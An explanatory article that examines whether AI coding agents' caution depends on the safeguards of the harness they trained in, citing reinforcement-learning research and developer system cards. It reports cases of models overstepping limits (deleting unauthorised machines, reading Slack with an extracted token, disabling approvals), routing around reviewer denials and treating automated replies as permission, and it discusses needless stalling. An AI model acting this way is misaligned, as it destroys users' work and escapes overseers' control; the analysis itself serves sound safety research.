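# Whether an AI agent's learned caution depends on the harness it was trained in

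## What a harness does and which safeguards it can supply

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands on a computer, editing files, opening web pages and sending messages. The model alone only produces text. The software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and returns the results. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses for programming.

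An agent that can run commands can also delete files or send private data to strangers, so most harnesses include safeguards. Some harnesses ask a person before an action goes ahead, some confine the agent to one part of the machine, and some withhold particular tools. Developers also train models to be careful, for example to ask before deleting something or to stay within the task. The two protections usually operate together, so it is hard to say how much of an agent's good conduct comes from each. The distinction starts to matter when someone removes the harness's safeguards and leaves the model to its own judgment.

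### The agent loop

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by a developer who built his own desktop harness, describes the cycle that all agents share. The harness assembles a request containing the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model's reply may include a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its inputs, such as the command-line tool and the command `ls`. The harness reads the call and decides whether to run it. It then adds the outcome to the conversation as text, whether the command's output, an error or a refusal, and sends the updated request back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call or the harness reaches a limit (about 100 steps in Joshi's case).

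Joshi treats the model as an untrusted part of this system: "its reply is a request, not a decision." Nothing the model writes touches a file until the harness's code acts on it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changing this surrounding software while the model stayed the same. By the same reasoning, moving an unchanged model into a harness with fewer checks may make the whole system more dangerous.

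### Approval prompts, sandboxes and tool restrictions

An approval prompt pauses the harness until a person allows or refuses an action the model has proposed. In Claude Code, the prompt shows the command, a short description and a choice of answers, one of which also allows similar commands in future. The protection depends on how well the person reads the prompt. The model usually writes the description, so, as Joshi points out, a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation. He recommends that the harness show its own warning first. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, also note that a single request to restructure some code can trigger dozens of prompts.

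A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, machines and networks an agent's actions can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so nobody has to watch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to commands and any programs those commands start. By default, the commands can write only to the working directory, the project folder the user is working in. The sandbox has gaps that a user might not expect. Anthropic says the harness's own file-editing tools and any external tool servers run outside it unless the user places the entire program inside a container or virtual machine.

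A tool restriction is a harness rule that withholds a tool or limits what it may do. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view. A narrower rule, such as one against commands beginning with `rm` (the standard command for deleting files), leaves the tool in place and blocks matching calls. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the text of a command and is not a security boundary around the program, since the same deletion can run from inside another command.

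These safeguards are common. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 had approval at the moment of action, 16 had configurable limits on scope (the systems, files and actions that the person in charge has authorised), and 14 had user-written policies.

### Permission modes

A permission mode is the harness setting that determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which the harness blocks. Claude Code has several modes, which range from strict to permissive. The table gives the usual behaviour of each, though there are many small exceptions.

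| Mode in Claude Code | Runs at once | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, read-only commands | A person gets an approval prompt |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands, `rm` included, inside the working directory | A person gets an approval prompt |
| plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until a person approves a written plan |
| auto | Reading, and file edits inside the working directory | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the action |
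| dontAsk | Reading, and whatever the user allowed beforehand | The harness refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few drastic deletions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Codex covers the same ground with two settings, which OpenAI's user documentation page *Sandbox* describes as separate controls. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can access: `read-only`, `workspace-write` (the project folder) or `danger-full-access`. The approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask: before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, or never. Because the two settings vary independently, an agent that never asks can still be harmless, as when `never` is combined with `read-only` and Codex can only read.

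A harness can also restrict an unattended run, in which no person is present to approve actions or answer questions. Anthropic states that non-interactive runs of Claude Code, from version 2.1.302, start in Manual mode unless the user chooses otherwise, and that the harness denies any call that would have needed approval. Joshi recommends that harnesses in general refuse such calls at once, with a message that nobody is there. He contrasts this with giving scheduled tasks the most permissive mode because it needs no setup. He recalls that, among the other harnesses he tried by hand, every one that had a most permissive mode dropped the sandbox along with the prompts. He kept no record of versions or dates, so this is weak evidence about any particular product, but it describes a real design choice in which one setting removes both protections.

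Auto mode is the newest of these safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they studied relied on a model to check each action against what the user had asked for. Claude Code now does, and from version 2.1.283 it starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default, so for many users a classifier is the first to review a risky command.

### One deletion in different harnesses

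Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space in a project folder. The folder contains a directory called `scans`, full of old photographs that the user never copied elsewhere or put under version control, which keeps past versions of files. The model always replies with exactly the same command, `rm -rf scans`, which deletes the directory and its contents without asking for confirmation or moving them to a recycle bin.

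In an attended harness with approvals, such as Claude Code in Manual mode, the command appears on the screen and does not run until the user approves it. The user recognises the name, chooses "No" and types that these are the only copies. The harness passes that comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the work continues after a few seconds' delay with no photographs lost. The photographs are deleted if the user is tired and presses "Yes", or if the user had earlier switched to acceptEdits, since `rm` inside the working directory then needs no approval, even with the user at the keyboard.

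In a sandboxed harness that runs commands without asking, the outcome depends on where the directory is. A sandbox checks what a command can reach but can't judge what the files are worth. `scans` lies inside the folder the agent may write to, so the deletion succeeds. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory. Codex's default arrangement has the same limit, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the folder's version-control records stay read-only. A user could therefore recover files already committed there, but the photographs never were committed. If `scans` had been elsewhere on the disk, the operating system would have blocked the command. If the agent had been running in one of OpenAI's cloud containers, which have no access to the user's own machine, it could only have destroyed the container's copy.

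In an unattended run with full access, the harness runs the `rm` command immediately, and the user finds out later. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the model receives an empty result or, in some harnesses, a stock message that the command completed with no output. Claude Code keeps one check even in bypassPermissions mode. If it recognises an attempt to delete the home directory, the working directory itself or a similar "critical path", it shows a prompt and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. The check does not cover an ordinary subdirectory such as `scans`, and a user can switch it off.

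Auto mode falls somewhere in between. The classifier's default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Before a command like `rm -rf`, the harness also checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. That would probably save the photographs, but it depends on a second model's judgment, and Anthropic says the mode does not guarantee safety.

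Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, suggest sorting actions for approval by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. Nobody can undo the command in this example, but its text is identical to that of a command that clears out a folder of temporary files, so a harness that checks only the text cannot tell them apart.

### Enforcement and disposition

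The deletion illustrates the difference between enforcement and a safety disposition. Enforcement is what the harness's code permits, whatever the model outputs. A safety disposition is a learned tendency of the model that lowers the risk of harm, such as asking before deleting, staying in scope or stopping when unsure. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation: "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." Instructions in the user's message or in a project's file of standing instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows. For that reason, Wang and colleagues rate plain-language policies as little better than the agent's promise to behave.

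The division is less clear in practice. The rule that blocks commands beginning with `rm` stops `rm -rf scans`, but `find scans -delete` does the same damage, so whether the photographs survive depends on whether the model looks for another way after being refused. Joshi lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action using a different command. He advises that every refusal message include its source and the fact that the action did not take place, because, he argues, a bare "denied" invites workarounds. Limits that a user states in conversation are another mixed case. In auto mode, the classifier will block a push to a shared repository if the user has said "don't push", but it works by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if the harness condenses a long session and drops that message.

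Let *p* be the chance that the model issues a harmful deletion without first finding out whether it is safe, and *q* the chance that the harness carries it out. The chance of losing the files is then *p* × *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2% and an attentive user catches 19 in 20 of these commands. Files are then lost once in a thousand tasks. Without the confirmation prompt, *q* is 1, and the same model loses files once in fifty tasks. A rather careless model can therefore have a long clean record in a harness where a user checks its commands.

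If the disposition holds when enforcement is absent, *p* should at least stay low as *q* goes to 1. That test is too weak, because whether an output is cautious depends on the harness. Where an approval prompt is certain to follow, proposing `rm -rf scans` is close to asking "may I delete this?", and a model that does so has not behaved badly. In an unattended run with full access, the same output is reckless, so behaving the same everywhere would count as a failure. A model whose caution held would, in the unattended run, list the contents first, look for another copy, move the directory somewhere safe, or end its turn with a question in plain words.

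Harness settings can also interfere with that last option. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code blocks the tool the model uses to ask the user questions. Anthropic says that auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification. Settings that remove approval prompts may therefore also discourage the model from asking questions that could replace those prompts.

### What a model can know about its harness

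To adapt its caution in this way, a model would need to know which safeguards surround it, and it can learn this only from its instructions, its tool list and the results it receives. It can't directly observe the permission mode, the sandbox's configuration or whether anyone is at the keyboard. A blocked tool is missing from the list, and a rule against certain commands is invisible until the model tries one. When a user approves a command by pressing "Yes" without adding a comment, the model gets the command's result, much as it would if nobody had looked. Refusals are evidence that a safeguard exists, but a long run of successes is poor evidence of whether one does.

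A harness's instructions can be wrong. Joshi holds that every factual claim in a harness's prompt should be true for the session that receives it, and admits that his own harness's prompt broke this rule by telling the model to use two tools that were not in the request's tool list. In another of his cases, an agent is told that a reviewer will check its work before merging, but no reviewer exists. In a third, the prompt says there is no sandbox while a tool's description says there is one, so an "operation not permitted" message looks like a fault in the machine. He traces some of these errors to sentences that a developer copied from a setting where they were true into one where they were not. This is one developer's account, mostly of one harness, and doesn't show how often such errors occur elsewhere.

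A model that wrongly believes it is unprotected may waste time on needless checks or misread a refusal. The opposite error can cause real damage. If a model's instructions wrongly describe a disposable sandbox, it has good reason to run `rm -rf scans`, since the command would do no harm in a throwaway copy. Anyone counting that deletion as a lapse in the model's caution must first check the instructions the harness supplied.

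## Why training could tie caution to the harness

A false description of the harness can lead a careful model to destroy files. The danger remains even when the instructions are accurate, because the model's caution may depend on safeguards that were present throughout its training. This dependence can develop without anyone making a mistake, because training selects behaviour by how well it performs in the situations that training contains. Researchers had studied the consequences in other kinds of machine learning before language-model agents came into wide use.

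### Two rules with the same score

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts simulated tasks, called RL environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The harness in which a model learns to act, or a close copy of it, is its native harness. If a native harness always includes a competent approver, one model might learn not to delete anything that nobody can restore, while another might learn to propose the deletion and see whether the approver objects. The photographs in `scans` survive either way, so the two models earn the same score if the approver's refusals don't lower it.

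In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind used in training. If training selects only for performance on such data, which of these models it returns is arbitrary. The team trained models for images, language and medical records, sometimes changing only the random seed that sets a run's starting point. Models with matching scores behaved quite differently in tests that went beyond the training data.

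Robotics has a mathematically exact example of how training can tie caution to the harness. A safety filter is software that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, φ, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. They define the reward for proposing action *a* in state *s* as the reward for φ(*s*, *a*), the action the robot actually carries out, and what happens next also depends on φ(*s*, *a*). So when the filter replaces a dangerous proposal with a safe action, the result and the reward are the same as if the robot had proposed the safe action itself. They prove that a robot trained to the optimum behind such a filter is both safe and optimal when it runs behind the same filter. The proof doesn't cover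 the robot without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robots that learn to cooperate with their filter, also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a safeguard is removed. Its agents moved around small grids, some with a "shield" that blocked unsafe moves. Over 5,000 episodes, averaged across six such games, agents that never had a shield broke the safety rule 1,023 times after learning. Agents that lost their shield suddenly broke the rule 502 times, those that lost it gradually broke it 5 times, and those that kept it never did. The paper describes the agents that lost it suddenly as "overly reliant" on the shield, but they still did better than agents that never had one, so they had retained some of what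 they learned with it. The agents were tiny and had learned only their game, so the result shows that training behind a safeguard can create reliance on it, but gives no estimate of how often this happens in language models.

A model that relies on a safeguard may still be very capable. In goal misgeneralization, a system that received correct feedback and performed well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin.

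Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of failure: training varied enough to build real skill, and a stand-in for the intended goal that matches it in training but not afterwards. "The approver would allow it" is a plausible stand-in for "it is safe". They also expect a model to learn a stand-in more readily when the stand-in is simpler than the real goal or brings reward more often. An approver replies within seconds, whereas the loss of a photograph may not matter until long after a training task has ended. Shah and colleagues add that behaviour can come to depend on features that never changed during training. An approval prompt that appeared in every training task would be such a feature. According to both papers, a model could learn either rule, but neither paper offers a way to predict which one.

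### How much risk a safeguard justifies

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows what reliance could cost. An agent is considering an action with benefit *b*. The action does harm with probability *p*, the harm costs *L*, and the harness stops the harm with probability *g*. (In the deletion example *p* was the rate at which a model issues harmful commands; here it is the risk of one particular action.) The agent should act when

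*b* > (1 − *g*) × *p* × *L*

which puts the highest acceptable risk at *b* / ((1 − *g*) × *L*). Let *b* be 1 and *L* be 100. In a protected harness with *g* = 0.9, the limit is 10%. In a bare harness with *g* = 0, it is 1%. An action with a 5% risk has an expected cost of 0.5 in the protected harness, so it is worth taking. In the bare harness the expected cost is 5, five times the benefit.

If every training task has *g* = 0.9, a model that has learned "accept risks up to 10%" makes the same choices as one that has learned the whole inequality. Their choices differ only when the safeguard changes. A model also learns less behind a better safeguard. At *g* = 0.99 the limit reaches 100%, so even an action certain to do harm would break even. The agent may never see the harm. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that learned the game Snake behind a shield lost no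 training games to collisions.

Care can also lower a model's score. Suppose the agent can inspect the files first, which lowers its score by 0.6 but always reveals whether the action would do harm. For the 5% action, inspecting and then acting only if it is safe scores 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 on average. Acting without inspecting scores 0.5 in the protected harness and −4 in the bare one. Training in the protected harness would therefore favour acting without inspecting, which is the worst choice in the bare harness.

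D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a different problem from underspecification, because here the training score and the desired behaviour conflict. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its predictions in the training data, but they would be missing when the classifier had to judge a lesion before a doctor had. If the problem is underspecification, so that careful and careless models score equally well in training, runs that differ only in their random seed should produce models that behave differently from one another in a bare harness. If the score conflicts with care, all of those models should show much the same defect.

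A few unprotected training tasks would give an adaptive model, which takes the 5% action only behind the safeguard, a higher average score than a model that always takes it. Leaving inspection aside, if a share *f* of tasks have no safeguard, the adaptive model averages 0.5 − 0.5*f* and the other averages 0.5 − 4.5*f*. The difference is 4*f*, or 0.08 per action when *f* is 2%. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

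A small advantage may still have no effect when training is imperfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure remains possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it minimises the largest expected regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best score achievable in a given situation. In the illustration, always acting has a regret of 4 in the bare harness, no matter how rare bare harnesses are. The paper's experiments used simple grid worlds, and the training methods did not always find the ideal solution.

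Unprotected tasks also help only if the model can recognise them. If nothing in its instructions or tool results distinguishes them, it must use one rule for both kinds. In that case, always taking the 5% action is better than always declining it unless more than one task in nine is unprotected.

### Five forms the dependence could take

A model may learn to leave judgment to whoever approves its actions. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties adding up. Training with an approver who was always right could produce a similar habit.

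Simulated tasks could also teach a model that its actions have no real consequences. In an RL environment, the deleted files are copies and the strangers who receive private data do not exist, so harm affects the reward only where the designers chose to score it. A model therefore loses no reward by treating every machine as a practice machine. It could learn this even in a harness without an approver. A wrong description of the harness can reinforce the lesson, as in the 2026 incidents in which models had been told they were in a sandbox that was not in fact closed.

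Training with sandboxes and tool restrictions could teach an agent that it may use whatever it can reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the learner never has a forbidden action available. Similarly, if a training sandbox holds only the files a task needs, the agent can reach only files it is allowed to use, just as the coin was always at the end of the level. On an ordinary computer, the agent may also be able to reach another team's passwords.

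Some models may learn to express every doubt by asking through a question tool. If such a model then runs in a harness without one, such as Claude Code in dontAsk mode, it may still recognise a danger but have little practice in responding any other way.

Finally, caution might attach to particular tool names or formats. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, it could have succeeded by following either colour or shape. Similarly, a model could learn to be careful with a tool called `delete_file` but treat the same deletion inside a script as ordinary code.

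Each form predicts a different result when a tester changes one thing and leaves the rest of the task alone.

| What the model may have learned | What to change | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The approver will judge | State, truthfully, that nobody reviews its actions | It checks no more often and issues the same risky commands |
| Consequences are unreal | Add plain evidence that the system is live, such as today's customer orders | It still treats the system as a test |
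| Reachable means permitted | Leave something within reach that the user has put out of scope | It uses the item without raising the question of scope |
| Caution means using a channel | Remove the question tool but leave ordinary replies possible | It notes the risk and goes ahead; restoring the tool brings the questions back |
| Caution belongs to a name or format | Rename the tool, or put the same action in a script | It takes less care over an identical effect |

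D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this kind contrastive evaluations. A single accident is much less informative. A model that runs `rm -rf scans` while unattended might have done so for any of the five reasons, or because its instructions wrongly described the directory as disposable. Contrastive evaluations can also mislead, because a model may behave well if it suspects it is being tested. The second row of the table is especially vulnerable to this.

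### The case for caution that carries over

All five forms assume that the model has learned a shortcut. The opposing view is that a capable language model is likely to learn something better, because it starts with a great deal of knowledge about lost data, backups and angry customers that the CoinRun agent never had. If it has learned why a deletion is harmful, it has in effect learned the inequality instead of a fixed limit. When its instructions say that nobody will review its commands, its estimate of *g* falls and its acceptable risk drops from 10% to 1%. On this view, removing safeguards should make the model itself more careful, though the system as a whole may still be less safe.

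The view that training would teach general caution has some support. One principle about irreversible harm covers every tool, whereas relying on the harness would require a separate habit for each safeguard, so the principle may be easier to learn. Shah and colleagues accept that a learning method's built-in tendencies usually make one outcome much more likely than the other, but their theory does not imply that the bad outcome is the more likely one. Varied training can also be enough to prevent the bad outcome. In one of their games, agents collected shields while monsters were present. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

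Robots can also learn to act safely without their filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) filtered a robot's unsafe actions during training and added a reward term that discouraged it from needing the filter. Their humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with the filter switched off. The extra reward is probably important, because a policy trained with a filter alone may come to rely on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this, and presents training that takes account of the filter's corrections as a way to teach the policy to propose safe actions directly. For language models, experiments on teaching the reasons behind rules are the closest equivalent.

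The optimistic case requires the model to have learned the right reason for caution and to read the situation correctly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system's goal is systematically biased, a better understanding of the world can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. If a model's main goal is to finish its task, and it learned to see approval prompts only as obstacles, it would treat their absence as an advantage.

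Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a toy example of how training can tie caution to the setting. An agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and in both it could exploit a flaw in the scoring for extra reward. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and aborted the run if it cheated in the simulation. A training method that searched directly for the highest total reward produced an agent that did the task honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action as though nobody were interfering, produced an agent that tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt say the second agent is arguably preferable because its flaw is visible. Reinforcement learning on language models usually credits the model's output with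 the score that the whole task earns, so it is probably closer to the direct search for reward.

Knowing which safeguards are missing could therefore make one model more careful and another less so. Early comparisons are inconclusive. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that the same model's compliance with harmful requests could rise, stay level or fall depending on the harness.

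### When nobody can answer

A model can also be too cautious, stalling or asking too many questions. Shah and colleagues gave a language model, Gopher, ten worked examples of asking a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to answer once it knew every value. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher learned this from a prompt rather than from training, but a model rewarded for consulting an attentive user could learn much the same rule.

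Such a question wastes a few seconds when a user is present, but it can end the work in an unattended run. In the illustration's bare harness, an action with a 0.5% risk has an expected loss of 0.5 and a benefit of 1, so the agent should go ahead. A model that stops to ask overnight gains nothing, because nobody is there to reply and asking has the same result as declining. An agent can also learn to stall without asking anything. In one of Carr and colleagues' games, an agent with no shield settled in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach and never moved towards its goal. Its average reward was −100, when the best possible was +991.

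A model that carries the strict 1% limit into the protected harness gives up 0.5 each time it declines the 5% action, while one that carries the 10% limit into the bare harness loses 4 each time it takes that action. In this example, one reckless action loses as much as eight needless refusals. But a model that stalls on routine work will refuse needlessly far more often than it would act recklessly, and its users may respond by removing whatever prompts and limits they can.

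An agent should skip a step if the risk is above the limit and no reversible alternative exists, then finish the rest of the task and put its question where the user will find it. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful actions. To distinguish a justified stop from stalling, a tester also has to know how risky the skipped action was and whether the agent completed the work that didn't depend on it.

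## What developers say about the safeguards present in training

Whether a model could have learned any of these habits depends on its training environment, which only its developer knows in full. Developers publish some details in system cards (reports on training, tests and risks released with a new model), guides for programmers, and the instructions that ship with a harness. OpenAI's documents on Codex give the most detail, because several describe what the company rewarded in training. Most other documents describe the finished product or test results, so readers can only infer what the model practised on.

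### How a Codex model asks for wider access

OpenAI tells its Codex models which safeguards surround them. A prompting guide from September 2025, several model generations ago, includes instructions telling the model that it will receive a description of the limits on its file and network access and of the approval settings (OpenAI, 2025). To run a command outside the sandbox, the model submits it with two extra inputs, `with_escalated_permissions` and `justification`, which turn the command into a request for approval with a reason attached.

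The guide lists occasions for requesting approval, including opening a graphical program, running a command that needs the network, and rerunning an important command that failed because of the sandbox. In the last case, OpenAI instructs the model, "do not message the user before requesting approval for the command." The list also covers potentially destructive actions, such as `rm` or `git reset`, that the user did not explicitly ask for. Before any of these requests, the guide tells the model to consider alternatives that don't need approval.

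Under this convention, a model requests approval to delete `scans` by sending `rm -rf scans` with a reason. This is careful behaviour, but it consists of filling in two named inputs in one harness. Of the five forms of dependence, the guide makes reliance on a particular channel the most plausible, and reliance on the approver's judgment somewhat plausible. The rule on destructive actions suggests less dependence, because a sandbox does not stop a deletion inside the project folder. The model itself has to recognise that the command is dangerous and unrequested before it can request approval.

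How the model learned to respond to danger depends largely on how OpenAI varied these settings in training. If it often trained with the approval policy set to `never`, it would have had reason to learn a response other than requesting approval, which it would not have had if it could always make that request. The guide only gives instructions for use, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

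OpenAI has also described how its own staff configure Codex. Rules in the harness let common harmless commands, such as viewing a proposed code change on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. Other rules block particular dangerous commands or send them for review. A model trained with such rules might learn to base its caution on command names, but OpenAI does not present this workplace configuration as a training set-up.

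### Training against destructive commands

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. A command such as `git reset --hard` restores the files to a known state but discards the user's uncommitted work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. This user made conflicting edits during the task, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. On a new test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, against 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The improvement is modest, and the models differ in other ways, so the scores don't show how much of it came from the simulated user.

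OpenAI used the same method for a newer model, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. A good record in Codex could therefore come from the training or from the added instructions. A user who ran the model in another company's harness would get only the benefit of the training.

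This is the clearest published case of a developer training caution into a coding agent's actions, and it makes two forms of dependence less likely for the actions the reward covered. The reward depended on whether the user's work survived, so the model gained nothing by leaving the decision to an approver. Harm also lowered the reward even though the user was simulated, so the model had less reason to learn that nothing in a practice environment matters. However, the reward covered only edits made during the task, whereas the photographs in `scans` were there before it began. It is also unclear from the description whether the simulated user answered approval requests.

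The 2025 card has a similar result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such instructions "in the coding environment" and tested it with attacks built for the Codex environment. The model got the maximum score of 1, and its predecessor, GPT-5-Codex, got 0.98. This result doesn't show whether the defence also works outside Codex.

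Training on destructive commands also does not ensure that a model applies a user's approval only to what it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a case from a simulation of the company's internal use. The user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three numbered virtual machines. When the model could not find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost.

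### A confirmation policy, present and absent

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy. The policy is a set of instructions, supplied to the deployed agent, on when it must pause for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with three earlier models on workplace tasks involving email, web browsing, sales software and similar applications. The tasks were adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but each had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran them with and without the policy.

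| Model | Any misaligned outcome, no policy | Any misaligned outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI removed the policy, one thing that a harness supplies, and kept the tasks the same, which comes close to the contrastive evaluations that D'Amour and colleagues recommend. Without the policy, Sol made unauthorised transactions about five times as often, while Astra made them about 1.6 times as often and so kept most of its caution. A company that built a product on Sol and wrote its own instructions could have ended up with a much less careful agent than OpenAI's own users had.

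Because the policy is only text, the comparison does not show what happens when someone removes an approval prompt that the harness enforces. Sol's results may also reflect a misjudgment of the user's wishes rather than reliance on a safeguard, since instructions on when to ask contain information about what the user wants. That explanation is less convincing for transactions that no one had authorised than it would be for a routine email.

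### Refusals and things within reach

Codex can also send some requests to a second model through a feature called Auto-review, which resembles the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. If the second model judges a command unsafe, the harness blocks it and returns a message telling the agent to avoid substantively similar actions. OpenAI tested how agents respond to these denials. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the denial, and its rate was still zero in a revised version of the test, where Sol's was 7.3%. Some models do retry a refused action by another route, at a rate that depends on the model, which partly answers a question Joshi left open.

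A companion test put the barrier in the environment, such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both models therefore respected the harness's refusals far more often than refusals from elsewhere, as one would expect if their caution were tied to the harness's own messages. But the Auto-review message is also clearer, because it includes an explicit instruction not to try similar things, whereas an "access denied" error could be a fault that the user would want fixed. OpenAI also notes that this test mostly covers low-stakes situations. It built both tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have improved by practising on them.

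OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, easier route to the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the models could reach but had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks of this kind, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks. If that is accurate, a penalty learned in some settings carried over to a new one, which counts against the idea that Astra treats whatever it can reach as permitted.

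In the same card, OpenAI includes a less favourable result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the stated scope did not mention the internet, Astra took out-of-scope actions, such as trying to slip malicious code into an outside open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the scope ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

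AISI also found that Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. This is worrying for unattended runs, because Astra recognised that it should ask and then accepted a reply that no person had sent. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence about real use. In the same card, OpenAI acknowledges that careless behaviour may come from a model mistaking a real environment for a toy one.

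OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past Codex tasks, using the production harness and simulated tool results. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged case, the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications, but Astra extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra was asked to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. It enabled every available action and turned off per-action approval, so the helper would run with nobody approving its actions.

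### Closed networks and monitored training

OpenAI's product documents suggest what a training environment might have looked like but don't confirm it. In the first version of Codex, in 2025, a container held the user's code, and the harness cut off internet access before the model started. In the current cloud version, passwords and other secrets are available only while the container is being prepared, and OpenAI deletes them before the agent starts. Training only in such containers would encourage a model to treat whatever it can reach as permitted. When OpenAI replayed the Codex tasks, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, though nothing connects that to the containers.

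However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) says that GPT-5-Codex learned from real coding tasks "in a variety of environments". Shah and colleagues' monster game suggests that variety can prevent a bad habit, but only if the relevant feature varies. Training on thousands of different projects in the same sandbox would not teach a model what to do without one.

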